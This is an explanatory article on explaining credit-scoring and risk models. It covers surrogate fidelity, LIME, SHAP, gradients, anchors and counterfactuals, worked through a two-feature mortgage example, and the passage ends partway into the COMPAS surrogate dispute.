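# Post-hoc explanations of black-box models, and building domain knowledge into models to make them explainable

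## What makes a model a black box, and what transparency would mean

Lenders, insurers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to predict whether a borrower will default, a claim is fraudulent or a patient is ill. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the model from past cases, and the result can be too complex for even its builders to understand. Such a model is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretable machine learning, try to show how models reach their predictions. They compute explanations for existing models, design models that people can read, or build expert knowledge of the subject into a model.

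Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because its model puts the applicant's risk of default above the bank's limit. The applicant wants to know what counted against her and what she could change before applying again, and US law entitles her to specific reasons. In *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019), written for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Croxson, Bracke and Jung expected even a sophisticated borrower to prefer a short summary of the main factors to a full account of the system. The loan officer may know something that is not in the file, such as a new job that starts next month, and has to judge how much it should change the estimate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that this is very hard to do with a black box. An auditor needs to find out whether the model disadvantages some groups of borrowers,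 and whether its predictions make economic sense or depend on a quirk in the data. The developer is looking for faults, and for signs of how the model will behave on loans unlike those it was trained on.

An explanation that satisfies one of these people may not help another. Jung and Bracke (2019), on the Bank of England's staff blog, compared a machine-learning model of mortgage default, built on data from 6 million UK mortgages, with a simple linear one. The two models had mostly the same main drivers, with the interest rate among the few exceptions, and that might have been enough for a manager who wanted to know what matters in general. But when they plotted predicted risk against the interest rate, the linear model's predictions formed a straight line, while the machine-learning model's were scattered dots that went up and down. A developer can find the linear model's prediction for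 a rate of 10%, which is outside the range of the plot, by extending the line. The machine-learning model has no line to extend, so the developer has to test it on such cases.

### Complicated models and secret models

Rudin says a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or because it is proprietary, meaning its owner keeps it secret. The mortgage model in the FCA paper is complicated because it combines the results of many decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions. A person can read any one tree but can't comprehend them all combined. COMPAS, a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is proprietary. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin concluded from its documentation that people could follow it if its owner published it.

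Publishing a secret model would let outsiders inspect it, but would do little to make a complicated one understandable. A bank can face both problems at once, because it often buys its models from outside. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cite a UK survey in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it. Owners also have a reason to limit the explanations they give. Chen and Storchan (2021), writing from JPMorgan in *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, warned that outsiders who collect enough explanations can reconstruct a confidential model. Credit-card applicants had already worked out one of the bank's approval rules, known as 5/24, just by comparing who got a card.

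### Three meanings of transparency

An interpretable model is restricted in form so that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. The right restriction depends on the field, and Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition is possible. For example, a toy scorecard for loan applications might add 2 points if the loan exceeds 90% of the property's value, 3 if the borrower missed a payment in the past year, and 1 if debts take more than 40% of income, with applicants refused at 4 points or more. An applicant with a 95% loan and one missed payment scores 5, and can see that an 85% loan would have lowered the score to 3.

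"Transparent" can mean at least three things when people say it of a model, according to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*:

- **Simulatability**: a person can take the inputs and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability**: each input, each number in the model and each step has a meaning that one can put in words.
- **Algorithmic transparency**: people understand the training procedure, and can prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution.

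The toy scorecard is simulatable and decomposable. If it had 400 lines, each line would still have a plain meaning, but the scorecard would no longer be simulatable because nobody would work through it by hand. A short scorecard that replaced "missed a payment" with an anonymous composite called factor 17 would not be decomposable, since anyone could do the sum without knowing what that factor meant. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the scorecard does, have algorithmic transparency, which deep neural networks lack. This may reassure a developer who retrains the model on new data, but it doesn't help the applicant.

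Lipton used these distinctions to challenge the common belief that linear models are always easier to interpret than neural networks. A linear model often needs heavily processed inputs to predict as well as a network, and so loses decomposability. Even the weight on a familiar input can be misleading, because its meaning depends on the other inputs in the model. In a model of flu risk, for example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

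### Why a plausible reason may not be the true one

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's predictions that a separate procedure produces afterwards. Two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, show how much each input contributed to a prediction. A local explanation covers one prediction, a global explanation covers the whole model, and neither can replace the other. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) say that understanding one rejected loan application calls for a local explanation, while looking for bias calls for a global one. In *Machine learning explainability in finance*, the full study of the UK mortgage model, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019) found that explanations varied significantly between groups of loans, so an input that matters on average may have had little effect on a particular refusal.

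One way to make a post-hoc explanation is to train a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate the black box. The usual measure of success is fidelity:

fidelity = cases in which the surrogate and the black box agree ÷ all cases compared

A surrogate's measured fidelity depends on which cases are used. Chen and Storchan objected that the usual measure covers every possible input, including combinations that no real borrower would show. Even with realistic cases, high fidelity does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computes. If the bank's model refuses people for missed payments, and nearly all the borrowers with missed payments live in three postcodes, a surrogate that looks only at postcodes might agree with the model 95% of the time. Yet it would be false to tell an applicant that she was refused because of her postcode, since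 the model never used it.

Plausibility guarantees still less, because it depends on the listener. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the moves in a task and another put the strategy into words. The developers had trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its sentences could sound right whether or not they described the first model's choices. He worries that developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are "misleading but plausible". People also give such explanations. Hiring and admissions decisions that officials attributed to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised discrimination.

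An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be wrong about the world. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish predictive accuracy, how well the model captures the relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, how well the explanation captures what the model has learned. In credit scoring, for example, Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending exactly as before. An explanation that a lower debt ratio raises the score may then describe the model accurately, although a borrower who lowers the ratio this way is no better able to repay.

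### Before modelling, in the model, or after training

A lender can seek explainability at three stages, which *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) calls pre-modelling, modelling and post-modelling. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) uses nearly the same scheme, as does Islam and Bundy's (2019) study of mortgage default, *Infusing domain knowledge in AI-based "black box" models for better explainability*. Islam and Bundy credit the scheme partly to Lipton, although his division has only two parts, transparency and post-hoc explanation.

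Before modelling, the lender studies the data and chooses the inputs, such as one debt-to-income ratio in place of a dozen raw account fields. Anyone can then read the list of inputs, but if the inputs go into a neural network, the calculation stays as opaque as before. When choosing the model's form, the lender might allow only short scorecards, or require that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. After training, the remaining option is a post-hoc explanation, which doesn't change the model or its accuracy.

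Domain knowledge is what experts already know about which factors matter and how. It can be built into a model before or during training. Islam and Bundy used it to choose the inputs, a stage they thought researchers had neglected. *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) criticizes the current taxonomy for leaving out methods that use it during training.

The terms are less settled than these schemes suggest. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for the ability to give reasons for its output, and they note that the US standards institute NIST defines the terms nearly the other way round. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026), interpretability means insight into the data and explainability means insight into the model. A contributor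 to a law blog at the University of Oxford (2026) remarked that AI researchers have no settled definition of explainability.

### Testing an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that they work. Explanations are needed when the people who set up the problem could not specify everything they care about. For example, a bank can tell an algorithm to minimise errors, but its idea of a fair loan decision may be too abstract to encode. An explanation lets somebody check whether a decision was fair. Doshi-Velez and Kim set out three levels of evaluation for testing whether explanations actually help people do this.

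*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. It provides the strongest evidence and is the most expensive kind of evaluation. For example, loan officers would handle applications with and without the explanations, and the experimenter would count how many of the model's mistakes the officers caught each way. Explanations written by people should serve as a baseline.

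*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. The experimenter may show them two explanations and ask which is better, or give them an explanation and an input and ask them to predict the model's output. A harder task is to say what would have to change for the output to be different. Choosing between two explanations mostly measures their appeal, and people can prefer one that is plausible but false. Predicting the output is a better test of whether people understand the model.

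*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy for quality, such as the number of rules in a model, the depth of a tree, or fidelity. These proxies are easy to obtain, but they are evidence of quality only if earlier experiments with people have shown that, for example, models with fewer rules are easier to understand.

### Accuracy when defaults are rare

Any claim that a readable model predicts as well as a black box depends on how one counts errors, and in lending the obvious count is nearly useless. Islam and Bundy worked with 113,130 mortgages, of which 198 had defaulted, or 0.18%. This is class imbalance: one outcome vastly outnumbers the other. A model that predicted "no default" for every borrower would be right 99.8% of the time and would never catch a defaulter. Two other measures show the failure:

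recall = defaults the model catches ÷ all true defaults

precision = correct default warnings ÷ all default warnings

One of their black boxes, a support vector machine (a model that separates two classes with a boundary), had an accuracy of 0.997, a recall of 0.881 and a precision of 0.356. They tested it on 30% of the loans, which would contain about 59 defaults. The scores imply that it caught about 52 of these and raised about 94 false alarms. Whether the model is good depends on how much a missed default costs the bank and how much a false alarm harms a borrower who would have repaid.

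### The dispute over black boxes

Rudin argues that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She holds that simple models usually predict about as well on orderly data with meaningful inputs, and she had not met a high-stakes problem that required a black box in her work, which included healthcare, criminal justice and financial risk. Others think this policy has real drawbacks. The FCA paper says that a simpler model will often lose some accuracy, and notes that patients accept drugs that trials have shown to work, even though nobody fully understands how they work. Lipton warns that a demand for transparency can be a concession to institutional prejudice against new methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use complex models that predict better, provided there are adequate safeguards, with tighter limits on models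 that help set the capital a bank must hold. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how much accuracy a readable model loses on records like a mortgage file, and how often an approximate explanation misinforms the person who relies on it.

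## How post-hoc explanations are computed

Most post-hoc methods explain a trained model by experimenting on it. A program changes the inputs of one case, runs the model on the altered copies and records how the output changes. This does not require access to the model's internals, so the same program can explain a neural network or an ensemble of a thousand decision trees. The methods below differ in which copies they make and what they compute from the results. Several produce a list of features with a number for each, but what the numbers measure depends on the method.

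The differences are easy to check on a small model. Model A predicts the risk of default from two yes/no features: a high loan-to-value ratio (the loan is large relative to the property's price) and a past delinquency (the borrower once failed to pay on time). Half of borrowers have each feature, and the two features are independent, so each cell of this table contains a quarter of borrowers.

| Predicted risk of default | No past delinquency | Past delinquency |
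|---|---|---|
| Low loan-to-value | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| High loan-to-value | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The average prediction is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.50) ÷ 4 = 0.25. The bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.22, so it refuses only borrowers with both features. The borrower in the examples is one of them, with a predicted risk of 0.50.

Either feature alone adds 0.10 to the lowest risk, but the two together add 0.40. The extra 0.20 is an interaction, an effect that comes only from the combination. A list with one number per feature cannot show the interaction separately, and each method handles it differently.

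### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The idea is that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be roughly simple around one case. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

f is the black box and x is the case to explain. L is the sum of the squared differences between f and g over a set of artificial cases, weighted by πₓ so that cases closer to x count more. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses.

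The standard software for tables of data carries this out in five steps, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out in detail:

1. Divide each numerical feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data.
2. Create 5,000 artificial borrowers by picking a bin at random for every feature, then a value inside that bin.
3. Run the black box on all of them.
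4. Note, for every feature, whether the artificial borrower is in the same bin as the real one. The more bins match, the greater the weight.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the black box's output from the matches, and show the largest coefficients.

The result might be "credit score between 580 and 640: +0.08". Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a text classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, so a developer could see that the classifier would fail elsewhere.

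Model A needs no bins and has only four possible records. With equal weight on all four, the best-fitting line is

risk ≈ 0.05 + 0.20 × (high loan-to-value) + 0.20 × (past delinquency)

The slope of 0.20 is the average of two effects. High loan-to-value adds 0.10 for a borrower with a clean record and 0.30 for one with a delinquency. Model A gives 0.50 for the refused borrower, but the line predicts 0.45 because it cannot represent the interaction between loan-to-value and delinquency.

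The user can get different slopes by choosing a different neighbourhood. If every mismatch with the borrower cuts a record's weight to a quarter, the slopes rise to 0.26 and the line predicts 0.492. Each answer is correct for its neighbourhood, and the data do not determine which neighbourhood is right. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the neighbourhood's width as hard to tune. A very wide neighbourhood makes the local explanation a crude global one, while a very narrow one leaves only records that match the borrower on every bin, so the regression has no differences from which to estimate slopes. *Explaining the Explainer* also proves that some widths make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

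Another choice is how to sample the artificial borrowers. The default procedure draws each feature separately, so it can produce combinations that are rare or impossible among real borrowers, such as a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. Because the draws are random, a second run can give somewhat different coefficients. A larger sample reduces this variation, and Garreau and von Luxburg show that the coefficients approach fixed values as the sample grows.

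LIME is reliable on linear models, in a sense that needs some care. With enough samples, it gives a coefficient of zero to any feature the model doesn't use, and a coefficient proportional to the model's own weight for the others. The two are not equal. When the neighbourhood is very wide and there are four bins, Garreau and von Luxburg's result for a linear model comes to

LIME coefficient = 4/3 × model's weight × (feature's average in the borrower's bin − its average over all bins)

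A borrower whose income is close to average will see a small number beside income, even if the model gives income a large weight.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a 1953 method for sharing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

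Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. If F is the set of all M features, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature i is added to S. The formula therefore averages how much the prediction changes when feature i is revealed, over every order in which the borrower's features could be revealed.

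For the refused borrower in Model A, the expected predictions are:

- with nothing known, 0.25;
- with only the high loan-to-value known, (0.20 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.35;
- with only the past delinquency known, also 0.35;
- with both known, 0.50.

If loan-to-value comes first, it gets 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 and delinquency gets the remaining 0.15. If delinquency comes first, the shares swap. Each feature's average share is 0.125, and 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.50.

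Lundberg and Lee call this exact sum local accuracy. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature is assigned zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the number assigned to that feature does not fall. The theorem applies only once v(S) is defined, and there are many ways to define it.

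An exact calculation is slow because the number of sets doubles with each feature, passing a million at 20 features. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's shortcuts, runs a weighted regression much like LIME's on a sample of these sets. Its weights force the fitted line through both the average prediction and the borrower's actual prediction, so its numbers add up to the difference between the two, which LIME's may not. TreeSHAP is a faster method for models made of decision trees.

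SHAP includes the effects of interactions in the values it gives individual features. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows how to separate them. In Model A, the refused borrower's 0.25 above the average consists of 0.10 for loan-to-value alone, 0.10 for delinquency alone and 0.05 for the combination. SHAP gives each feature half of the 0.05, for a total of 0.125 each. For a borrower with a high loan-to-value and a clean record, the same calculation gives loan-to-value only 0.075. A bank that publishes "high loan-to-value: +0.125" as if it were a fixed penalty would be wrong about this borrower.

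The problem disappears when the model has no interactions between features. Such a model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate function of each feature. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that the version of SHAP most software computes is exact for additive models, even when the features are correlated. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the borrower's value and the average.

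SHAP is local in that it explains one borrower's prediction, but it does this by replacing her features with values from the whole population. Contrary to a common belief, it does not examine how the model behaves near her own feature values, so its result can be very different from the effect of a small change in her circumstances.

SHAP values also depend on the scale of the model's output. Many credit models work in log odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the risk. If a user explains Model A's log odds, the average output corresponds to a risk of about 0.224, not 0.25, and each feature's share is 0.62 in log odds. A logistic regression, the traditional credit-scoring model, is additive in log odds but not in probabilities, so SHAP recovers its terms exactly only on the log-odds scale.

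### Filling in the features that are "unknown"

A model usually can't run if the value of a feature, such as past delinquency, is missing. To compute v(S), the program has to fill in the missing values and average the model's output over the possibilities. There are two main ways to do this.

The *observational* method averages over borrowers who share the known values. If only loan-to-value is known, and it is high, the method uses the delinquency records of borrowers with a high loan-to-value. The *interventional* method uses the delinquency records of all borrowers. The two methods give the same result in Model A because its features are independent. On real credit files, where late payments, high balances and repeated loan applications tend to occur together, their results can differ considerably.

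Suppose the file also contains a flag for missed phone bills. Model A does not use it, but it matches past delinquency for every borrower. Interventional SHAP gives the flag zero and leaves the other two features at 0.125. Observational SHAP gives 0.133 to loan-to-value and 0.058 each to delinquency and the flag, because the flag's value reveals whether the borrower has been delinquent. The flag therefore receives as much credit as delinquency, even though it has no effect on the decision.

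Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each method suits a different purpose, and that an applicant who wants to know why the bank's model refused her needs the interventional one. The researchers tested this using a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The interventional ranking produced a much larger fall. This is unsurprising, because a feature's interventional SHAP value in a linear model is the amount by which the output changes when that feature moves to its average. The test still shows a drawback of giving the applicant the observational ranking, which would include some features the model barely uses.

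Observational values are more useful to someone who wants to learn about the world or look for hidden discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on data from 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Observational SHAP still assigned importance to body mass index because the model used correlated features such as waist circumference. An auditor could use the same method to look for a lender's indirect use of a protected characteristic, although Chen and colleagues note that simpler correlation checks would also find it.

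Interventional averaging runs the model on records that could not exist. For example, a credit card's utilisation is its balance divided by its limit, so replacing one of these three values while keeping the other two makes the record inconsistent. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) avoids this by treating the three as a single block.

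Most published SHAP values are interventional, even where the text doesn't mention it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in observational terms but assumed independent features to make the calculation feasible. According to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used Python package for SHAP computes the interventional version.

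### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient is the list of a function's slopes, one for each input. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied gradients to image classifiers. The slope for each pixel indicates how strongly that pixel affects the score for a class such as "dog", and a picture of all the slopes is called a saliency map. The usual way to calculate gradients requires access to the inside of the model, which LIME and SHAP do not need.

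A yes/no feature has no slope, so Model A needs a smooth version:

risk = 0.10 + 0.10a + 0.10b + 0.20ab

Here a stands for high loan-to-value and b for past delinquency, and both can take any value from 0 to 1. At the refused borrower's position (a = 1, b = 1), the slope for each feature is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. At the safest borrower's position, it is 0.10. The sum of the two 0.30 slopes has no particular meaning.

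*Integrated gradients*, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), fixes this by comparing the case with a baseline. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x and collects the slopes on the way:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions always sum to the difference between the two predictions. If the baseline is a borrower with neither feature, each slope rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.30 along the path, so each feature gets 0.20, and the two add up to the 0.40 difference between 0.10 and 0.50. If the baseline is a = b = 0.5, where the risk is 0.25, each feature gets 0.125, the same as with SHAP. This baseline is unrealistic, though, because a borrower can't have half a delinquency.

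For images, the inventors suggested a completely black picture as the baseline. A loan file has no such obvious blank, because a zero balance counts in a borrower's favour while zero income counts against them.

Gradients describe a linear model perfectly because they are its weights, but they are useless for decision trees. A tree's output is constant except for jumps at its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as Günther and colleagues point out. This largely explains why gradient methods are less common in credit than in image recognition. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, reports that combinations of decision trees usually outperform neural networks on credit data.

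### Anchors

Two years after LIME, the same researchers proposed a method that replaces the list of numbers with a rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, were concerned that LIME's users could not tell how far an explanation reached, and might apply it to cases where it was false. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the case, that almost guarantees the model's decision whatever the other features are. Two quantities describe it:

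precision = share of cases meeting the conditions that get the same decision

coverage = share of all cases that meet the conditions

Precision here measures how often the rule agrees with the model's decisions, not with actual defaults. The user sets the minimum precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it to 0.95. The program starts with an empty rule, tries adding each possible condition, and estimates the precision of each candidate by running the model on sampled cases. It keeps the best candidate and repeats until the samples give enough confidence that the rule meets the minimum. The best qualifying rule is the one with the largest coverage. This search doesn't maximize coverage directly, but it finds a short rule, which will tend to cover many cases.

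In Model A, the empty rule has a precision of 0.25 for a refusal, since the bank refuses a quarter of all borrowers. "High loan-to-value" raises it to 0.50. Only "high loan-to-value and past delinquency" reaches 1, with a coverage of 0.25. For an approved borrower with neither feature, "no past delinquency" reaches a precision of 1 by itself and covers half of all borrowers.

Ribeiro and colleagues also explained a model of 400 decision trees that classified LendingClub loans as good or bad. One anchor for a bad loan was a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For a score between 649 and 699, the model predicted a good loan if the amount was between $5,400 and $10,000. The first rule is easy to apply to other borrowers, but someone with a score of 640 can't infer from it that 650 would be enough.

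The user has to choose how to sample the other features here as well. For these loans, the program fixed the conditions in the rule and drew the other features together from real data, which avoids many of the impossible combinations that LIME creates. A rule with 95% precision on last year's applicants may still be less precise on a different population.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the outcome, for example "with a loan of 85% of the property's value, you would have been approved". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed these for people affected by automated decisions, who could use them without understanding the model. The program searches for an altered record x′ that minimises

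λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the altered record's output is from the desired output y′, and the second measures how far the altered record is from the original. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The function d determines which changes count as small, and hence what advice the borrower gets. The 2017 paper suggests dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, and adding up the results. A £1,000 change in income then counts for little if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce answers that alter only a few features. The formula needs adjusting for yes/no features, because the median absolute deviation is zero for any feature that fewer than half of borrowers have.

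The refused borrower in Model A has two counterfactuals. Removing either the high loan-to-value or the past delinquency lowers the risk to 0.20, below the threshold of 0.22. The changes are equally large, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one, but the borrower may be able to raise a larger deposit, while she cannot undo a missed payment. The paper recommends giving people several counterfactuals for this reason, and starting the search from different points can produce them.

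Of the five methods, only this one and anchors depend on the threshold. If the bank lowered it to 0.15, the borrower would have to remove both factors, but her SHAP values would still be 0.125.

Günther and colleagues distinguish between strong and weak counterfactuals. A strong counterfactual is the nearest record with a different decision, so no smaller change would have worked. A weak one is nearby but not guaranteed to be the nearest. Practical programs usually search only locally and return weak counterfactuals, so a borrower who is told she needs an extra £20,000 deposit may need only £12,000.

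A counterfactual can show that a model uses a protected characteristic. The 2017 paper trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and some of the counterfactuals for black students changed their race. But race may have affected a decision even if the counterfactuals don't change it.

### What each number means

All the outputs for the refused borrower are correct, and they still differ:

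| Method | Output for the refused borrower | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights | 0.20 for each feature | How much does this feature change predictions on average in the chosen neighbourhood? | How much does it matter for this exact borrower? |
| SHAP | 0.125 for each feature | How can one share out the gap between this prediction and the average? | How far would the risk fall if she removed one factor? (By 0.30.) |
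| Gradient | 0.30 for each feature | How steep is the model at this point? | What would a large change do? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of neither feature | 0.20 for each feature | How can one share out the gap between this prediction and the baseline's? | Is the baseline a sensible comparison? |
| Anchor | "High loan-to-value and past delinquency: refuse" | Which facts are enough to secure this decision? | What would reverse it? |
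| Counterfactual | Remove either factor | What small change would reverse the decision? | How much did each factor contribute? |

Two methods can therefore disagree without either containing an error. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) compares LIME, several forms of SHAP and other methods on models that include one for German credit data. The methods' importance scores differed notably in size and even in sign. All of the methods describe the model, so none shows what causes people to default.

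### Use in credit and bankruptcy models in 2025 and 2026

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes SHAP as often the first technique that practitioners try on a black box, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* says that finance uses both SHAP and LIME widely. Researchers tend to use SHAP only where a model offers no explanation of its own. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), for example, reads a logistic regression's contributions from its coefficients and uses SHAP for XGBoost, a program that builds combinations of decision trees. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) combines both approaches in one model. A logistic regression makes the basic prediction, a machine-learning component corrects it, and TreeSHAP explains the correction for applicants on whom it has a large effect. The researchers repeat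 the calculation on 500 resampled versions of the test data and flag explanations whose ranking of features is unstable.

An explanation for one applicant typically looks like the one in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) for a customer of the lender Home Credit. The average predicted risk was 0.119 and the applicant's was 0.185. The named factors that raised it included high use of the credit limit, weak external scores and cash-machine withdrawals. SHAP guarantees that all the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the two predictions, but the largest one came from a group labelled as all remaining features, so the explanation doesn't attribute it to any specific feature.

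Studies of company bankruptcy mostly use SHAP for global explanations. The usual method is to compute SHAP values for every case and average their absolute values for each feature. In Model A this gives 0.10 for both features. In *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (2026), a stress score based on the text of annual reports accounted for 38.8% of the total, company size for 25.9% and profitability for only 1.0%. The paper treats these figures as describing how the fitted model uses each feature, not as causal effects. Profitability can have a low share even if profits are vital to a company's survival, provided the other features carry most of the same information.

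Other papers draw stronger conclusions. *Bankruptcy Prediction via Hybrid Resampling and Stacking Ensemble Techniques* (2026) found retained earnings, return on assets and debt ratios near the top of its rankings, and took the agreement with bankruptcy theory as evidence that its models had learned economically plausible signals. This agreement is a useful check, but a ranking by average size omits the direction of each effect, so a model could rank debt first and still predict a lower risk of bankruptcy as debt rises. Maktum, Pulgam and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Based Framework For Bankruptcy Prediction In Corporate Finances*, used 78,682 records of US companies and offered SHAP values as actionable advice, together with traditional measures such as the Altman Z-score, which combines several financial ratios into one warning number. SHAP values don't predict what would happen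 if a company changed a ratio, as the gap between 0.125 and 0.30 in Model A shows. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) says that SHAP's mathematical properties "ensure the fairness and reliability of its interpretability". Those properties govern how the values add up and how they respond to changes in the model, but they don't show that a lender chose a suitable comparison group.

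That choice of comparison can determine the reason a refused applicant is given. The official interpretations of Regulation B, the US rule on reasons for refusing credit, describe several ways to select those reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. In Model A, comparing the refused borrower with an approved borrower who has a high loan-to-value and a clean record attributes the whole excess risk of 0.30 to past delinquency. Comparing the same borrower with an approved borrower who has a past delinquency and a low loan-to-value attributes all of it to loan-to-value.

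Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in a simulation of credit-bureau records. They explained one refused applicant's score twice, with the same model and record but different comparison groups. She had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, she scored lower mainly because of the delinquency. Compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were closer to hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average, she scored lower mainly because of her revolving credit use.

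## Whether explanations match what the model does

A lender can choose a sensible comparison group and still give a refused borrower a reason that had nothing to do with her refusal. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanation always carries this risk. She defines an explanation as a separate model, or surrogate, that replicates most of what the black box does. If the surrogate matched the black box perfectly, the lender could discard the black box and use the surrogate. But a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and nobody can be certain whether a given explanation is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

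Her claim that explanations "must be wrong" follows from this definition, but it does not apply to every post-hoc method. Counterfactuals, for example, are partial without being false. In the two-feature Model A, it is exactly true that the refused borrower's risk would fall from 0.50 to 0.20 without the past delinquency. This fact cannot replace the model, because it covers only one borrower and one change.

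The harm from a surrogate's 10% error depends on who reads the explanation. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the bank's model on 9,000 of 10,000 applications. A manager who wants to know what drives most decisions may be little affected, but an applicant among the other 1,000 gets a reason for a decision the model did not make. The overall fidelity figure can also hide where the errors are, as accuracy does when defaults are rare. If the bank refuses 10% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 90%. The bank should therefore measure fidelity on refusals separately.

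The bank can also check each applicant by running both models on her file before giving her the surrogate's reason. This weakens Rudin's argument, since the bank can find out where their outputs disagree. But a surrogate whose outputs match the model's may still be unfaithful, like the one that looked only at postcodes.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Rudin's main example is an analysis of COMPAS, a score used in US courts to estimate the risk of reoffending. In *Machine Bias* (2016), written for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. One regression used race, age, criminal record and other facts to predict who would get a higher score. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get one when the other facts were held equal.

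Rudin treats this regression as a linear surrogate for COMPAS and says ProPublica wrongly concluded from it that COMPAS depends on race. She says COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

An artificial example shows how a surrogate can go wrong like this. Suppose a score uses only age, and gives 9 points to people aged 20 and 3 points to people aged 30 or 40. In the data, half of group X are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in group Y is 30. This linear surrogate reproduces every score:

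score = 3 + 3 × (member of group X) − 0.3 × (age − 30)

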